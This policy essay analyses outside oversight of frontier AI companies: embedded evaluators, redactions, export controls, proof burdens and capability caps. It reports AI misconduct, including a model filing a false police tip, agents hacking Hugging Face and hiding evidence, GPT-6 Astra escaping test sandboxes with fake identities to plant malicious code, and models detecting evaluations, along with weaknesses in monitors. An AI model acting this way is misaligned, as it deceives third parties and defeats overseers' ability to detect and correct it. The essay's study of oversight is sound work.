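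With estimates this uncertain, other researchers would want to look at the evidence, but they mostly can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

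Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a good argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would make it too.

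Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to find out more, and Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. White (2026) refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A committee of politicians may not be the best place to keep trade secrets, but AISI already handles confidential information about Anthropic's models and could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything.

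METR's access was valuable. Twice in three weeks, it found that a private version of a report was less reassuring than the public one. But most readers are still relying on trust, now in METR instead of Anthropic. I think that is an improvement, since METR has less reason to play down the risk, but it leaves readers heavily dependent on a few people.

Access also helps less when there is more material than people can read. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. There were so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

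### How late the public hears

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The public learned of it on 9 October from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also disclosed other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

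Nobody was hurt, but the tip ended up marked as spam, which is part of the problem. The police had the tip all along but had no reason to think it came from an AI model, so only people at Anthropic could connect it to Claude. METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August, but they were there to study how fast research was going. An outside evaluator who relies on a company's records can't easily find an incident that the company hasn't noticed.

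The Hugging Face investigation had a similar difficulty. OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on site. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, Reuters reports. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have based their report on incomplete records.

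Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's assessment may help check this allegation, because it covers whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Incidents may also become harder to find. METR warned in October that AI agents were starting to cover up evidence of what they had done.

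### Independent, dependent or for show

In its reviews, METR repeatedly criticised the company that gave it access, so it doesn't look like a captured evaluator. METR also spent three weeks trying to get past each of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses in them.

Its dependence on the companies is easier to see in how it gets its information. When METR and Redwood wrote up the Hugging Face incident, they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admitted that this affected what they wrote and redacted. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they say that apart from the redactions they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, since other evaluators may make the same compromises without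 telling anyone, or without noticing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Whether the reviews are performative depends on what companies do afterwards, and there is little evidence about that. In both its October and November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would say that if the risk really was low, but a company could also be content with an evaluator that always criticised its arguments and accepted its conclusion. The reviews also came late. METR's November review assessed the risk from models that Anthropic had in July, although METR had already tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

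The most informative test would be a review that found the risk was *not* low while the company still had time to act. The oversight would clearly be influencing the company if it then delayed a model or limited its use, but the sceptics would be right if it went ahead and let the evaluator's access lapse.

Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did this, outsiders could see whether companies gave less access after a critical report.

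A company could also test its evaluators by planting faults for them to find, as software testers sometimes do. Suppose OpenAI hid 20 cases of misbehaviour in its records, and the assessors found 15 of them along with 6 real cases. If they caught real cases at the same rate, about three-quarters, there would probably be about 8 in total, and they would have missed 2. This estimate would be too optimistic if real cases were harder to find than planted ones, as they would be if a model was trying to hide them. Someone other than OpenAI would have to choose the faults, because OpenAI could plant easy ones and advertise the high score.

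The public bodies need different tests. The obvious test for CAISI is whether it can publish again, including when its findings embarrass the president's advisers. For AISI, it is whether a company that dislikes its findings keeps giving it early access to models. The EU AI Office has the least reason to worry about losing access, because it can legally require it. If it finds much more to criticise in a model that METR or AISI has also examined, that would suggest that evaluators that rely on voluntary access have been withholding criticism.

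## What can be done when oversight gives a warning or fails

A warning about an AI system protects people only if somebody has the power to act on it and does so before the harm happens. An embedded evaluator such as METR can tell the public that a company's case for safety is weak, but it can't stop the company from training or releasing a model. In June 2026 the US government got two models switched off without publishing its reasons. Three months later OpenAI released a model although one of its outside testers had called its own test results largely inconclusive.

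### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block everyone who wasn't a US national from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as an export controls directive that cited national security. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic already tightly restricted Mythos, the more advanced model, because of fears about hacking.

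The order arrived in the afternoon. By late that night Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. Anthropic would probably have found it hard to separate foreign from American users in a few hours, since most websites don't check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers to consider whether they now need a way to do so.

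The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) calls this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The step was quick, but export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so they were a poor fit for a model that might be dangerous in anyone's hands. Under the order as Anthropic described it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost access. Anthropic's American staff could also have kept using both models to build the next ones.

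Officials lifted the restrictions within weeks without having said what they were afraid of, so other companies didn't learn what would get their own models switched off. The administration already disliked Anthropic, which makes an unexplained order harder to trust.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By one account, OpenAI released its model Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, supports a narrower version of this account.

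Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In one, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Astra reasoned for as long as it could, it wrote in about half the samples that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. In the card's summary of its work, Apollo doesn't call Astra unsafe or advise against releasing it.

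AISI, the British testing body, found more to worry about. It gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and did things like inventing fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. These were simulations, and Astra often suspected this, so AISI couldn't say how far Astra's behaviour would carry over to the real world. AISI found no sign that Astra sabotaged safety research.

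OpenAI admits in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. It says it released Astra anyway because the model is more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In OpenAI's simulation of internal programming tasks, for example, the monitor raised 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol.

This shows at most that Astra is better behaved than Sol, and a lower rate of serious incidents can still be too high. Astra can also do more damage. It is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If each serious incident did three times as much harm as before, 34 incidents would do about 40% more harm than 73 did previously.

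OpenAI responded to the warnings. It extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and it promised not to let models become harder to monitor "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that they were aligned. The card doesn't specify the limit. OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to release Astra in the US, so it decided for itself whether the evidence was good enough, even though it wanted to sell the model.

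### Who may stop a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to overrule a company by restricting a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Losing that market would be expensive, but the company could still use the model on its own computers in California, where the model might be helping to design its successor.

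Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but President Trump could veto it. The main bill before the current Congress, the FRONTIER Act, relies on private verifiers, and the power it describes in most detail is revoking a verifier's licence.

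Within six months, Anthropic has proposed three different versions of a power to block AI models. In June it proposed that a government agency be able to block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the rules would cover only developers that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

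In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Then on 30 November came Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for a law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) describe them roughly as follows:

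1. Companies assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to build a successor.
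5. The government can block the training or use of a model whose capabilities have passed certain limits if the safeguards haven't improved to match.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, likes most of this but doubts that the first two principles would constrain companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the major companies already test their models, and asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually uses.

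### Who has to prove what

The leaked draft and Amodei's fifth principle could lead to opposite decisions about the same model, even if everybody agreed about the evidence.

Suppose that before testing, experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the tests. A dangerous one passes nine times out of ten, because it usually recognises them. The model passes. The chance that it is dangerous is now

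(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9%.

When overseers don't understand an AI system well, the evidence in most cases is too weak to prove either that it is dangerous or that it is safe, so the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose tests have barely changed estimates of a model's risk. If officials have to show a court that a catastrophe is likely, they will lose, and the company can release the model. If the company has to show that the risk is below 1%, the company will lose. When overseers understand a system well, the evidence is usually strong enough to settle the matter under either rule.

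The rule also affects how much evidence companies will gather. Suppose there were a better test that a dangerous model would pass only one time in a hundred. A model that passed it would have about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. A company that had to prove its model safe would gladly pay for that test, but one that could release its model unless someone proved it dangerous would have little reason to, and might prefer not to know the result.

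American regulators work under both kinds of rule. A drug maker has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but for dietary supplements, the government generally has to show that a product is unsafe. Ephedra, a weight-loss supplement, could cause heart attacks and strokes. The Food and Drug Administration proposed restricting it in 1997 but didn't ban it until 2004.

The word "imminent" in the leaked draft would make the officials' job even harder. A model that behaved well for two years while its owners gave it more and more access might be extremely dangerous without any catastrophe being imminent. By the time officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to go to court.

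Making companies prove safety can also do harm. In the example, the model that fails to get approval is harmless 91% of the time, and sick people may be waiting for what it could discover. If nobody knows how to prove that any very capable model is safe, the rule amounts to a ban on such models, and legislators should know this before they vote for it.

### A wait between generations

Amodei's fourth principle, a required wait between model generations, doesn't require anyone to prove anything. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. Even if training took no time, a company that had to wait 90 days between generations could build only about four a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

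The wait would give overseers much more time than they get now, such as the three days Apollo had with Astra. But it limits how often a company can take a step, not how large each step is, so a company might save up its improvements for one big jump. It might also take steps small enough that no model counted as "much more capable" than the last. And the wait ends on a fixed date whatever the testers have found, so someone still needs the power to extend it.

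Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

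Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start in January. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. An embedded evaluator could check the dates and the use of the exemption if Anthropic let her see its schedules and what its staff were doing with the new model.

### A cap on how far AI may exceed people

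Some people would rather limit AI capability. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would slow down some of the signatories' own work.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and humans become more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman say they would rather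 never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

To know when a model has reached a limit, they would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it gives the correct token only 1/4, its perplexity is 4. In general, for a passage of N tokens in which the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N,

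log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower number means better predictions. Researchers also call this number the loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a first limit for log-perplexity and not cross it until they have reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He published the company's figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 reached about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model started to solve open problems in mathematics that Pachocki and his colleagues had thought about for years. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

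The appeal of a cap is that overseers wouldn't have to understand a model to enforce it. They would only have to measure it. The trouble is that perplexity measures only part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

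| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also thinks a cap would change what companies do. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing the task properly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train, and might then leap forward once the limit rose.

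Companies could game the measure too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/4. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 4. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, although it is no better at predicting the word. A company near the limit could therefore make its model look weaker by using fewer, longer tokens. Measuring perplexity per word or per letter would solve that problem, but a company could still choose harder test text.

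Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that companies are difficult to compare and that perplexity does not measure what reasoning adds. He and Altman therefore want other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitors, checks on how much AI is speeding up research, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before internal use. This would be harder to game than a single number, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

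Nobody has said where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's proposal also doesn't say who would check that companies respected the limit or what would happen if one didn't, and that it gives governments no specific role. Choosing the limit would be partly guesswork. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't compare models with people, so it can't directly measure the gap that Altman and Brockman want to limit.

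### Not building it until control is shown

A simpler proposal is that nobody should build a superintelligence until someone has shown that people can control it. The best argument for it is that people can end a delay but might never regain control once they lose it. Suppose a superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, and that building it now instead of later would add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. One per cent of the eight billion people alive today is 80 million, so any wait shorter than eight years would save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting people born later. If the added risk were 10 points, the wait could be nearly 80 years.

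Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban. When Amodei published his plan, Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. Altman and Brockman have said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control, which sounds close to this position, but they want to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

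The main objection to a ban is that it would bind only those who obeyed it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and because he expects the technology to bring great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can do this safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, since his worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply.

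Including everyone would require a way to catch cheats, and that may be getting harder. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and many with far fewer. If companies keep finding more efficient methods, someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model on few enough chips to hide. This is an argument against a ban, but equally an argument for agreeing on one sooner, while training still takes a conspicuous amount of hardware.

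A ban "until control is shown" also requires someone to define what would count as showing it. Before a superintelligence exists, legislators would have to accept either evidence from weaker systems or a proof that nobody yet knows how to write. Otherwise, the ban would be permanent in practice.

### Handing some decisions to AI

If people built a superintelligence, they would have to decide how much to leave to it. In late 2026, critics began using the word "handoverism" for plans to let AI systems take charge, on the theory that well-designed ones would govern better than people.

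The best argument for handing over some decisions to AI is that people may already be doing so without admitting it. Suppose a superintelligence gives a minister a 10,000-page plan for rebuilding the electricity grid, and neither she nor her advisers can understand it. If she rejects every plan like this, the country gets little benefit from the system, but if she approves them all, the system is making the decisions even though she signs them. It might then be better to work out openly which systems deserve trust, and for what. Some decisions also need to be made faster than people can make them. An AI monitor could halt a misbehaving agent in a second, while a person who gets an alert at three in the morning might take twenty minutes.

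The main objection is that a less capable overseer may not be able to tell which system to trust. A mistake could also be permanent, because a system powerful enough to run things well would be powerful enough to refuse to give up control. This objection is weaker when people can easily reverse what the system does. An AI monitor that can stop other agents but not start them could still do harm, for example by halting a hospital's computers, but people could switch the computers back on.

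Most people who spoke in the debate rejected a full handover. thezvi summarises several of their positions. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at Anthropic, disavowed what the policy writer Dean Ball called a "silent consensus" in favour of it. Apollo Research warned of the risks and called for companies to report how much of their AI development they had automated, so that governments could see a handover coming. Such reports would help even officials who couldn't judge the models, since a company can count the experiments that no person designed or checked.

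Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the present path. According to Mowshowitz, it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

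According to Axios, a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to AI, and rival executives were criticising it. In response, Amodei called the idea that he wanted this absurd. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by claiming that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, it wouldn't justify giving up self-government to a dictator or an AI. He distinguishes governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often worth having. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

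Mowshowitz opposes a handover too, but he doubts that others who reject it have an alternative. He writes in *AI #197* (thezvi) that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He expects strong pressure to hand over more and more, and there is some reason to agree with him, because a company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for a committee. The same could be true of armies. Each step might look reasonable to the people taking it. He knows of no way to avoid a handover without ending up with something at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.
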